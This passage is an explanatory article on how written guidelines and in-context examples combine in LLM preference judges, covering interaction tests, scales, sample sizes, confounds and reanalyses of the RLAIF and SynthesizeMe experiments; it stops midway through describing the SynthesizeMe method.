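# Combining in-context examples with written guidelines in LLM judges

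## What guidelines and examples do in a judge's prompt

A preference judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chat assistants, that reads a question with two candidate responses and names the better one. Developers use such judges because human judges are slow and expensive. The verdicts depend heavily on the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. Developers commonly steer a judge by putting written guidelines or examples in the prompt. Guidelines state what to reward and are called principles, a rubric or a constitution, depending on their form. Examples are past cases shown with their verdicts. A prompt with k examples is called k-shot, or zero-shot if it has none.

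Here is an invented prompt with neither aid:

> Which response to the question is better? Answer A or B.
>
> Question: Can I freeze cooked rice?
>
> Response A: Yes. It keeps for about a month.
>
> Response B: Yes. Cool it and freeze it within an hour, because bacteria that survive cooking can grow in warm rice. It keeps for about a month. Reheat it until it is steaming hot.
>
> Better response:

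The judge has to supply its own standard. Most people would probably pick B for the safety advice, though someone who wanted a quick yes might pick A. Suppose the human label is B.

A judge can also score one response alone or rank a longer list, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey, *From Generation to Judgment*. Judges usually compare pairs when the aim is to match human preferences. Verdicts over many questions can be used to rank models, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, for this purpose. Verdicts also serve as training data for reward models, which learn to give a response a numerical score. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, describe judges that supply feedback directly during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that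 shifts a model toward whatever scores well. In these training uses, another model learns the judge's mistakes, so a few points of accuracy can matter a good deal.

### Accuracy and human disagreement

Accuracy is the share of comparisons on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. On the rice question, the judge scores one if it picks B and zero if it picks A. Random guessing would score 50% over many pairs without ties. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found accuracies between 79% and 85%, excluding pairs that people had labelled ties.

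They object to raw accuracy because it counts lucky matches, and they prefer Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and p_e is the share that would match by luck alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had 85% accuracy but a kappa of only 0.51. Ties probably explain part of that gap. In a two-way choice with balanced labels, p_e is 0.5, and 85% accuracy would give a kappa of 0.70. Kappa in that setting equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it ranks two prompts tested on the same pairs in the same order as accuracy does.

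The labels are a more serious limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96% on JudgeBench, where the labels record which response is objectively correct, but 85% on MT-Bench, where they record which response a person preferred. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain most of that difference, because people disagree about preferences. When Zheng and colleagues left out ties, two human experts agreed with each other on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons, while GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85%.

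A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose that nine in ten labellers choose B for the rice question. A judge that answers B matches a randomly drawn labeller 90% of the time, while two randomly drawn labellers match each other only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. When each label is one person's vote, the highest agreement a judge can reach is the average share of labellers who choose the majority answer, and no guidelines or examples can lift it above that.

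How often people disagree depends on who they are and which pairs they compare. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three LLM judges all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A five-point accuracy gain from a new prompt is therefore about as large as the difference that changing the labellers can make.

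Guidelines could settle some of this disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disputed comparisons to causes such as length, format, personal taste and the handling of refusals, and the rice question is a dispute about length. A guideline that put brevity first would settle it in favour of A. But that would raise accuracy only if the human labellers had worked from the same rule, and here they did not.

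Guidelines and examples also have more room to help on some pairs than on others. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn. All five agreed on about a quarter of the turns, and the judge's performance closely followed the level of human agreement. A good judge is probably already right on pairs where everyone agrees, and there is nothing to learn from pairs where people split evenly, so any gains from guidelines or examples have to come from the pairs in between.

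### Position bias

If the two rice responses trade places, the better one is now A, and a sound judge changes its letter to match. Many judges keep the same letter, at least on close pairs, which is called position bias. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%.

Newer models vary widely. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first slot's share of wins differed from one half, and got 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge can score near zero and still be biased, because favoring the first slot on some pairs and the second on others can balance out on average. Counting the pairs where the winner changes after the order is swapped avoids this problem. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*,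 had four judges compare summaries of nearly equal length and required them to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout.

Zarei and colleagues also found that judges favoured the slot next to the source article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. Moving the article from before the summaries to after them could reverse the bias. Guidelines and examples also change a prompt's layout. Zarei and colleagues did not test whether this affects the bias, but the possibility is a reason to run every version of a prompt in both orders. The standard remedy, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, is to declare a winner only if the same response wins both times and to call the pair a tie otherwise.

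Position bias also complicates what a gain in accuracy means. Suppose accuracy is an average over both orders, with no ties. A judge that flips on a pair is right once and wrong once, so it scores one half there. If it flips on a share f of pairs and has accuracy a on the rest, then:

accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f / 2

With f at 30% and a at 90%, accuracy is 78%. Halving the flips to 15% while a stays at 90% raises accuracy to 84%. An aid could therefore add six points by making the judge more consistent, without giving it any new information about what people prefer. Examples in particular may work this way. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, three examples raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they cautioned that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy. They kept the zero-shot prompt as their default, partly because the examples made each call four times as expensive.

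### The same prompt with guidelines, examples or both

With guidelines only, the rice prompt might read:

> Which response to the question is better? Prefer the response that is more helpful. Prefer the response that is more concise. Answer A or B.
>
> *(the rice question and its two responses)*

With two examples only:

> Which response to the question is better? Answer A or B.
>
> Question: How long should I boil an egg?
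>
> Response A: Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one.
>
> Response B: Eggs are a popular breakfast all over the world. Boil yours for seven to ten minutes.
>
> Better response: A
>
> Question: Can I thaw chicken on the counter?
>
> Response A: No.
>
> Response B: No. The outside gets warm enough for bacteria to grow while the middle is still frozen. Thaw it in the fridge.
>
> Better response: B
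>
> *(the rice question and its two responses)*

And with both:

> Which response to the question is better? Prefer the response that is more helpful. Prefer the response that is more concise. Answer A or B.
>
> *(the egg and chicken examples, with their verdicts)*
>
> *(the rice question and its two responses)*

### What guidelines can convey

A guideline can name a criterion that the judge would otherwise ignore or underweight, and it applies to questions that resemble none of the examples. For example, "more concise" applies to a question about tax law as well as one about rice. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the same model under two different rubrics as two different judges, because the rubric changes what the scores measure.

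But general words leave a lot open to interpretation. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric that asks for helpful, factual and clear answers. A judge using it may give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a shop's return policy. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about the rule "minimize harm" in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. A model may count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and may switch between these readings unpredictably.

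Guidelines can also conflict. On the rice question, "more helpful" favours B and "more concise" favours A, and the prompt doesn't rank them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the latitude this leaves to whoever is judging "discretion". Judging also takes discretion when no listed principle bears on a pair, but the egg question needs none because response A is both shorter and more specific. Buyl and colleagues measured discretion in two datasets of human safety preferences and judged the amount excessive. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) concludes from their work that a large part of alignment data consists of conflicts or of cases that no principle settles, so the principles people actually enforce can differ a good deal from the written ones.

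Clearer guidelines could solve some of these problems. "Prefer the shorter response unless the longer one adds safety advice" would decide the rice question without any examples. In a test on 5,000 scenarios, He et al. made judgments more consistent across a panel of models by revising ambiguous rules, although consistent judgments may not match the ones people would make. But a writer has to notice a gap before closing it, and gaps tend to show up in particular cases.

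### What examples can convey

The chicken example shows when extra length is justified: the longer response wins, presumably because its extra sentences keep the reader from getting ill. In the egg example, the extra words add nothing useful. Both examples also demonstrate the output format, a single letter, which helps with a model that might otherwise write a paragraph or refuse to choose. Courts use past cases in a related way. He et al. note that the duty to follow earlier rulings narrows how a judge can interpret a law, even when its text stays the same.

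What the examples lack is the reason. A bare choice, as Buyl and colleagues argue, does not record why one response won or how the annotator weighed competing principles, and it offers little guidance on other wordings. At least three rules fit both the egg and the chicken verdicts:

- prefer more usable detail
- put safety first and otherwise penalise small talk
- prefer whichever response would satisfy a cook

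All of these rules give B on the rice question, so a judge that has inferred the wrong rule still gets the right answer there. The rules give different verdicts on a question about sharpening a knife if one response describes the angle and strokes in detail and the other is brief but warns the reader to keep fingers clear of the edge. Examples in a small set can also share features by chance. Both examples here concern food, and if both verdicts had been A, the judge might have learned to prefer that letter.

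Examples are most informative when they closely resemble the case being judged. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, judges that saw human labels for responses to the same prompt agreed more with each other and came closer to the researchers' own careful labels on 30 test items. This is about as favourable to examples as a test could be, since an ordinary judge has to generalize from examples of different cases. In the study's fullest condition, the labels even covered the response being judged, which nearly gives the judge the answer.

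In principle, guidelines and examples could each make up for a weakness in the other. The chicken verdict ranks helpfulness above brevity for at least one sort of case, and the words "helpful" and "concise" reduce the number of rules that a judge might infer from the verdicts. But the second aid could also be wasted. A capable model may already favor kitchen advice that mentions food poisoning, in which case neither aid would do much to improve its verdict on rice. Or the examples may contradict the guidelines, so that the judge can't follow both.

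### Constitutional AI used both

Judging by written principles goes back largely to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a method from the AI company Anthropic for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. For each comparison, the researchers showed a model a conversation, one principle and two responses marked (A) and (B). They drew the principle at random from a set of 16, one of which favoured whichever response sounded more like someone wise, ethical, polite and friendly. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two letters as the label. If the model put 70% on (B) for the rice question, the label would be a 70% preference for B. They labelled 182,831 comparisons this way, trained a preference model on these and on human labels for helpfulness, and used that model to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

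The method is named and known for its principles, but its feedback prompts also contained worked examples. Bai and colleagues placed several before each comparison, each with its own randomly drawn principle and a pre-written pair of responses. In a variant with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the examples also included hand-written reasoning. They summarize the approach by saying that human supervision comes from the principles "along with a small number of examples used for few-shot prompting".

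Those examples probably did little to explain the principles. In the chain-of-thought variant, each one has an empty slot for a principle, while the reasoning and verdict below it stay fixed. In one example, which compares two outlines of an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire, the verdict favours the second because it follows the formatting instructions, whichever principle fills the slot. Such an example can teach the form of the task and a style of argument. Examples served a similar purpose at an earlier stage of the method, where the model criticises and rewrites its own responses. Bai and colleagues state that they added them because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. They compared labels with and without chain of thought, and soft labels with hard ones, but their results do not show how much the principles and the examples each contributed.

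Later systems have continued to combine guidelines and examples. For its reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave LLM judges nearly the same annotation guideline that its human annotators used, followed by up to eight labelled comparisons. A prompt with both costs more to run than a prompt with only one, and someone has to write the guideline and collect the examples. Whether the expense is justified depends on what each aid adds when the judge already has the other, which can't be determined from the accuracy of the full prompt alone.

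## How to test whether two effects add

A 2×2 comparison measures this directly. The same judge works through a set of comparisons with four prompts: one with neither aid, one with guidelines only, one with examples only and one with both. The four rice prompts above are such a set. If a stands for accuracy, the interaction is

I = a(both) − a(guidelines) − a(examples) + a(neither)

Regrouping the terms makes the formula easier to read:

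I = [a(both) − a(examples)] − [a(guidelines) − a(neither)]

The left bracket is what the guidelines add to a prompt that already has examples, and the right bracket is what they add to a bare prompt. If the guidelines add the same amount to both prompts, I is zero and the effects add. Exchanging guidelines and examples leaves I unchanged, so there is no need to decide which one modifies the other. Epidemiologists apply the same four terms to pairs of risk factors, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls the result the "interaction contrast".

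### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a hypothetical judge scores 70% with neither guidelines nor examples, 76% with guidelines alone and 74% with examples alone. Guidelines raise the score by six points and examples by four, so if the effects add, the judge scores 80% with both.

| Accuracy with both | I, in points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | +3 | gains above the sum |
| 80% | 0 | additive |
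| 78% | −2 | overlap |
| 73% | −7 | interference |

At exactly 76%, on the border between overlap and interference, the examples add nothing once the guidelines are there.

A negative I can mean either overlap or interference. Suppose the examples alone had reached only 71%. The sum would then predict 77%, and an I of −2 would put the full prompt at 75%, one point below the guidelines alone. This would be interference, even though I is the same as for the overlap in the table. Comparing the full prompt with the better single aid distinguishes the two cases. This comparison doesn't require testing the bare prompt, but calculating I does. A developer who is going to use the guidelines anyway may need to test only two prompts, the guidelines alone and the guidelines with examples, to measure what the examples add.

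A positive I doesn't always mean that the two aids help each other. Suppose the chosen examples all have the verdict A, and this biases the judge toward that letter. Examples alone then lower accuracy from 70% to 64%. Guidelines alone raise it to 76%, and the full prompt also scores 76% because the guidelines cancel the harm from the examples. This gives I = 76 − 76 − 64 + 70 = +6, although the developer would do just as well by deleting the examples. The four names in the table fit only when each aid helps on its own, which is one reason to publish all four accuracies and not just I.

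### Percentage points or log-odds

Suppose a judge's accuracy is 70%, and adding either examples or guidelines alone raises it to 80%. If gains in percentage points add, using both should raise it to 90%. But the same addition can give a total above 100%, which is impossible. If accuracy starts at 85% and either one alone raises it to 93%, using both would have to raise it to 101%.

Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the judge's accuracy, the odds of a correct verdict are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Each aid alone raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, which raises the odds from 2.33 to 4, a factor of 1.71. If the second aid has the same effect on a judge that already has the first, the odds become 4 × 1.71 = 6.86, or 87.3% accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: 0.85 + 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.93.

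The direction of an interaction can differ between the two scales. If the full prompt scores 88.5%, I is −1.5 points, which means overlap, but on the log-odds scale the same result is about 0.12 above the sum. Other scales raise the same issue. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

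The case for log-odds comes from the way evidence combines. Suppose the judge is undecided about the rice question, with odds of 1 to 1 that the human label is B. The guidelines are evidence that favours B by a factor of three, and the examples favour it by a factor of two. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the factors multiply and the odds become 6 to 1, or 86%. The logarithms add: 0 + 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. If the examples only repeat what the guidelines already imply, the odds stay at 3 to 1. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe how models learn from a prompt in these terms:

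log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the ratio of how well two competing hypotheses explain the prompt. In one model, evidence from examples grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the twentieth example adds less evidence than the second.

This argument is about the judge's belief on one question, whereas accuracy is an average over many verdicts. If a judge already leans toward the right answer, further evidence for that answer improves its odds but not its accuracy. So independent aids need not add exactly in the log-odds of accuracy either. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates a similar problem in memory tests, where two manipulations have effects that add in the strength of a memory but interact in the share of items recalled, because recall is a curved function of strength. Statistical models that estimate a separate difficulty for each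 question get somewhat closer to the hidden quantity. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends one family of these models, generalized linear mixed models, in a 2026 publication on AI evaluation.

The right scale depends on the question. A developer who wants fewer wrong verdicts should count percentage points, since each wrong verdict matters equally wherever the judge started. Someone asking whether guidelines and examples carry separate information should look at log-odds as well. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, makes a similar distinction between the additive scale for public health and the multiplicative scale for questions about mechanism. Disagreement among labellers complicates the test on either scale. If it caps accuracy at 85%, the judge can't reach 90% or 87.3%, and even independent aids would appear to overlap.

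Interference is the only outcome that holds on every scale, provided that each aid helps on its own. In the table, examples raise accuracy from 70% to 74% without guidelines and lower it from 76% to 73% with them. Stretching the scale cannot turn that fall into a rise. When the effects keep their direction, as in overlap, some stretching will always make them add. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* takes this general result from measurement theory. A claim of overlap should therefore state the scale used. Reporting the four accuracies as well lets readers redo the sum on another scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* describes a table for medical studies that serves this purpose by showing separate and joint effects side by side.

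### Which verdicts change

Explaining why two effects add or overlap requires looking at individual verdicts as well as accuracies. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 comparisons right with neither aid, and each aid alone corrects 12 wrong verdicts and spoils 2 right ones, for an accuracy of 80%. Suppose also that a verdict changed by one aid stays changed when the other is added. If the aids change different verdicts, together they correct 24 and spoil 4, and accuracy is 90%. If they change the same verdicts, accuracy stays at 80%.

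If the two aids correct mistakes independently, accuracy with both should fall between the results for full overlap and no overlap. For example, if each aid corrects a random 12 of the 30 wrong verdicts, they share 12 × 12 / 30 = 4.8 corrections on average, and accuracy with both is about 85%. Unrelated aids should therefore overlap slightly, and two aids whose effects add in percentage points overlap less than expected by chance.

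Two aids may well share more corrections than chance predicts, because some wrong verdicts are nearly right already and almost any help would correct them. Panels of judges can be redundant in a similar way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models made so many of the same errors that they were worth about two independent votes, and rewording the prompt barely changed that. But those were different models, so the result doesn't establish whether two aids to one model are as redundant.

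Each comparison can be given its own interaction value. Let s be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

d = s(both) − s(guidelines) − s(examples) + s(neither)

The average of d over all comparisons is I. There are 16 possible patterns of right and wrong, and these five show what d picks up:

| Neither | Guidelines | Examples | Both | d | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | wrong | right | 0 | only the guidelines correct it |
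| wrong | right | right | right | −1 | either aid corrects it |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | right | +1 | it takes both aids to correct it |
| right | wrong | wrong | wrong | +1 | either aid spoils it |
| wrong | right | right | wrong | −2 | each aid corrects it, but together they fail |

When the two aids change the same verdicts, 12 comparisons have a d of −1 and 2 have a d of +1. The total is −10 per 100, which matches I = 80 − 80 − 80 + 70. The table shows that shared damage counts as a positive interaction, just as real cooperation does. An I of zero can mean that every d is zero, or that many +1s cancel an equal number of −1s. Experimenters should therefore report how many comparisons fall into each of the 16 patterns, or release the verdicts.

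Some of these changes will be noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of similar quality 50 times each, and a single run differed from the judge's own majority verdict 13.6% of the time on average. If an aid corrects 12 of 100 verdicts and spoils 2, it changes 14, which on pairs like those would be hard to distinguish from a second run of the same prompt. Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs and shuffled the order of the responses, so easier pairs in a fixed order would probably flip less. Still, an item-level table needs a baseline count of the verdicts that change when the prompt stays the same. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs also helps. Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for that vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

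### How many comparisons it takes

Interactions are hard to measure because I combines four noisy numbers. At 75% accuracy, the variance of a single verdict is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If each prompt judges its own separate set of n comparisons, the variances add up:

standard error of I = √(4 × 0.1875 / n) = √(0.75 / n)

The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The true effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the false-alarm threshold plus 0.84 for the power). For an interaction of two points:

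n = 0.75 × (2.8 / 0.02)² = 14,700 comparisons per prompt

The four prompts together need 58,800 comparisons. MultiPref has 10,461, too few for even one prompt. With 500 comparisons per prompt, an experiment could reliably detect only interactions of nearly 11 points or more, which is more than most aids, such as examples or guidelines, could be expected to add on their own. Published 2×2 tests of preference judges are few and small, so they are seriously limited in the interactions they can detect.

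Detecting a two-point gain from one aid, averaged over prompts with and without the other, takes 3,675 comparisons per prompt, a quarter as many as detecting a two-point interaction. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, argues that interactions are also usually smaller than average effects. An interaction half the size of the average effect takes sixteen times as many comparisons to detect. An experiment with 80% power for the average effect has 10% power for an interaction of that size, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. A large interaction found in a small experiment is therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

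Using the same comparisons for all four prompts reduces the number needed, because a hard pair tends to be hard under every prompt and much of that difficulty cancels out of d. The number needed is then 19,600 times the variance of d. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that pairing roughly halved the variance of the difference between two models. If the results for all four prompts were correlated to that degree, 7,350 comparisons would be enough. Two prompts for the same model probably agree more often than two models do. If d is +1 or −1 on a fifth of the comparisons and zero on the rest, about 3,900 would be enough.

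Running each prompt several times reduces the variance from random flips. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a sample-size formula for two models in which K runs divide this part of the variance by K, and the same reasoning extends to four prompts. Suppose the variance of d is 0.375, of which 0.2 comes from random flips. Five runs per prompt reduce the total to 0.215, and the number of comparisons needed drops from 7,350 to about 4,200. The number of model calls nearly triples, but human labels are often scarcer than model calls.

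All of this assumes that the comparisons are independent. Comparisons built from MT-Bench share just 80 questions, and judging one pair in both orders does not give two independent comparisons. Miller found that accounting for related questions more than tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. If the standard error triples, an experiment needs nine times as many comparisons for the same power.

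Testing whether two effects add requires testing the difference between the gains. A common mistake is to compare their statistical significance instead. Suppose examples add 4 points without guidelines and 2.5 points with them, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the 4-point gain is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that guidelines make examples redundant. The gains differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.1 if they are independent, so the difference is not significant. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes this mistake as one reason why so many small interaction studies appear to succeed.

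The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant I as proof that the effects add. With 500 separate comparisons per prompt, the 95% confidence interval around I is ±7.6 points, so the effects could still overlap strongly. To support a claim of additivity, experimenters can decide beforehand how large an interaction would matter, say three points, and check that the whole interval lies inside that margin. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, this takes about 3,200 separate comparisons per prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind, together with a null test that compares two samples of the same model. For a similar null test of a judge, experimenters could run one prompt four times, treat the runs as the four conditions, and measure how far I is from zero.

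### Confounds

A large sample does not help if the four prompts differ in more than the presence of guidelines and examples.

The most obvious difference between the prompts is length, since the full prompt is always the longest. If every added word lowered accuracy by the same amount, the effect would cancel out of I. But if accuracy drops only past a certain length, the drop could affect the full prompt alone and look like interference. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied judges that look for errors in a text. Burying the source document among ten irrelevant ones lowered the judges' recall, the share of real errors they found, by 2 to 5 points. Padding the shorter prompts to match can do its own harm. In the same experiments, a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the real source raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free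 answer. A better control might keep the example questions and responses but leave out the verdicts, so that the prompt has the same length and topics.

The choice and order of the examples matter too, as does the wording of the guidelines. For judges that grade AI agents' use of software tools, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that minor wording changes can shift agreement with the reference labels by 1 to 5 points, which is as large as the interaction in the sample-size calculation. Adding more comparisons does not reduce this error, as Messing (2026) points out for wording and the choice of judge in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In Messing's safety data, wording had almost no effect averaged over judges, but its effect varied from judge to judge.

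The same logic should hold for examples. Suppose I averages zero over all possible example sets but has a standard deviation of three points between sets. An experiment with one set would typically misestimate that average by about three points, even with a million comparisons. Averaging over nine sets would typically reduce the error to about one point. So a good 2×2 comparison crosses several versions of the guidelines with several sets of examples and shuffles the examples within each set. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, so it is only practical to test a few, chosen at random.

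Choosing examples with the guidelines in mind can produce either result. The egg and chicken cases above illustrate "more concise" and "more helpful" respectively, so the examples-only prompt already conveys some of what the guidelines say, and the two effects will tend to overlap. If a developer instead chooses examples that settle questions the guidelines leave open, such as when safety advice justifies a longer answer, the gains are more likely to add. Both are sensible ways to build a prompt, but the resulting I would not carry over to examples chosen some other way.

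Writing the guidelines from the same examples creates a similar problem. If someone reads the egg and chicken verdicts and writes "prefer usable detail, and penalise small talk", the guidelines summarise the examples, and either may add little for a judge that already has the other. To find out how guidelines and examples combine in general, experimenters would have to write the guidelines without seeing the example pool, draw the examples from that pool at random, and test on comparisons that weren't used for either.

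## Experiments that gave preference judges both

No published experiment on preference judges appears to meet all of those conditions. Two come close enough to make the interaction worth calculating. One, at Google, used ordinary preference data, and the other, at Stanford, involved predicting individual users' choices. Several papers from 2026 tested only some of the four prompts, or tested all four but changed the examples from one prompt to the next.

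### Detailed instructions and examples for PaLM 2

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Bai and colleagues had not done. They also searched for the judge prompt whose verdicts best matched human labels, and in the process tested different combinations of guidelines and examples. Their judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large from 2023, is now outdated, but the experiment's design is still the cleanest one available.

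The judge had three tasks: to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, to pick the more helpful of two chatbot replies, and to tell a harmful reply from a safer one. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities, which should remove much of the position bias.

The guidelines came in a preamble at the top of the prompt. A base preamble did little more than ask which response was better, while a detailed one resembled the instructions that human raters get. For summaries, the detailed version explained four criteria at some length: coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The examples were hand-picked to cover a range of topics. These are the accuracies with no examples and with two:

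| Task | Neither | Detailed preamble | Two examples | Both | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 77.4% | 75.7% | 76.3% | −0.7 |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 67.6% | 66.8% | 67.3% | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 70.1% | 72.1% | 71.6% | −1.2 |

The full prompt was not the best on any of the three tasks. On summaries the detailed preamble did better alone, on harmlessness the examples did better alone, and on helpfulness the best of the four prompts had neither. The terms from the previous section fit only harmlessness, because it is the only task where each aid helped on its own. The result there is interference, by half a point. On helpfulness both aids hurt, and the positive I means only that using them together hurt less than the sum of their separate losses. With one example instead of two, I has the same signs (−1.1, +0.7 and −0.9).

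None of these interactions is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error for the accuracies, but if each prompt had been used on a separate sample of 3,500 comparisons, the 95% margin on the interaction I would be about ±3 points. In fact, all the prompts were used on the same comparisons, which probably narrows the margin to about ±2 points. Only the 2.7-point gain from adding two examples to the base preamble on harmlessness looks reliable.

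To explain why examples helped only on harmlessness, Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge already understood summaries and helpfulness well enough for examples to be "unhelpful or distracting". They think the detailed preamble helped on summaries because that task is more complex. But the examples may have helped on harmlessness mainly by making clear which number to write. The base preamble told the judge to choose the most harmful response, and the prompt then ended with "Preferred Response=", so a judge could easily pick the wrong one. In one of the two examples, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the verdict after "Preferred Response=" is the number of the reply that explains how. If the examples mainly cleared up this confusion, the gain is weak evidence of what examples can teach a judge about harm.

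For helpfulness, the base preamble already contained a short guideline, asking for the "most helpful and honest" response. The preamble column therefore measures the effect of adding a page of detail to that sentence. The extra detail seems to add nothing for a task as familiar as helpfulness.

#### More examples, other examples

With the detailed preamble, accuracy on summaries fell from 77.4% with no examples to 76.3% with two and 69.8% with eight. The total drop of 7.6 points is far too large to be noise, and the researchers had checked that every prompt fitted within the model's context length. They didn't report eight examples with the base preamble, which would have helped show whether the examples were harmful by themselves or whether the drop came from combining them with the detailed preamble, or from the length of the prompt.

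The researchers checked whether they had simply picked bad examples by running the base preamble on summaries ten times, each time with one randomly chosen example. The best run reached 76.1% accuracy, the same as with no example. If a random example were as likely to raise accuracy on those comparisons as to lower it, the chance that none of the ten would raise it would be about one in a thousand. So for this judge and this task, the problem was with examples in general. The check covered only single examples with the base preamble, and it doesn't show how much I would vary from one example set to another.

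Human disagreement could also have left little room for improvement. Labellers agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of comparisons in the summary dataset, about the same as the judge's accuracy. However, Lee and colleagues kept only the summary comparisons where the labeller was highly confident. People presumably agree more often on those, so the highest accuracy a judge could reach in this test was probably above 77%.

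#### With chain of thought

Lee and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for chain of thought, and here the examples did worse. With the detailed preamble, adding two of them lowered accuracy on all three tasks:

| Task | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 77.4% | 76.8% |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Harmlessness | 70.1% | 69.9% | 69.2% |

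This reverses the earlier result on harmlessness, where adding two examples to the detailed preamble improved results by 1.5 points. However, the examples in these prompts were different because they came with sample answers that gave reasoning before a verdict. For summaries, that reasoning included scores for each summary on the four criteria in the preamble, so a judge could have learned much of the guideline from the example.

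Lee and colleagues ran the base preamble with chain of thought only without examples, where it scored 77.5%, 69.1% and 70.6%. Their results therefore can't show whether guidelines and examples interact differently when the judge reasons first, as judges now commonly do. That would also require a run of the base preamble with both chain of thought and examples. With no examples in the prompt, the interaction between the preamble and the reasoning was −0.8, −1.1 and −1.2 points. Each figure is within the noise, but all three are negative. Perhaps a judge that reasons before answering comes up with criteria like coherence and coverage by itself.

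The best prompt for judging summaries used the detailed preamble with chain of thought. For helpfulness, the best prompt used the base preamble with chain of thought, and for harmlessness, it used the base preamble with two examples. None of these prompts combined detailed guidelines with examples.

Differences of this size in label accuracy can affect the model trained on the labels. Lee and colleagues trained one summarizer on labels from the base prompt, which were 76.1% accurate, and another on labels from the best prompt, which were 78.0% accurate. Human raters preferred the second summarizer's output 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. Some of that preference could be due to chance, because only two summarizers were compared.

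### A persona and examples for each user

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) took on a harder problem in the other crossed experiment, reported in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. People disagree about which response is better, so they tried to predict each person's choices from a handful of that person's earlier ones. Their prompts can include examples, which are past comparisons by the same user, and a persona, a written description of what the user seems to like.

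The method has three steps:

1. A model reads some of the user's past comparisons, knowing nothing else about the user, and reasons about which response they would have preferred. Whenever it predicts the wrong one, the method throws that reasoning away. After ten attempts on random subsets, the method keeps the batch of reasoning that best predicts other choices by the same user.
2. The model turns the surviving reasoning into a persona.
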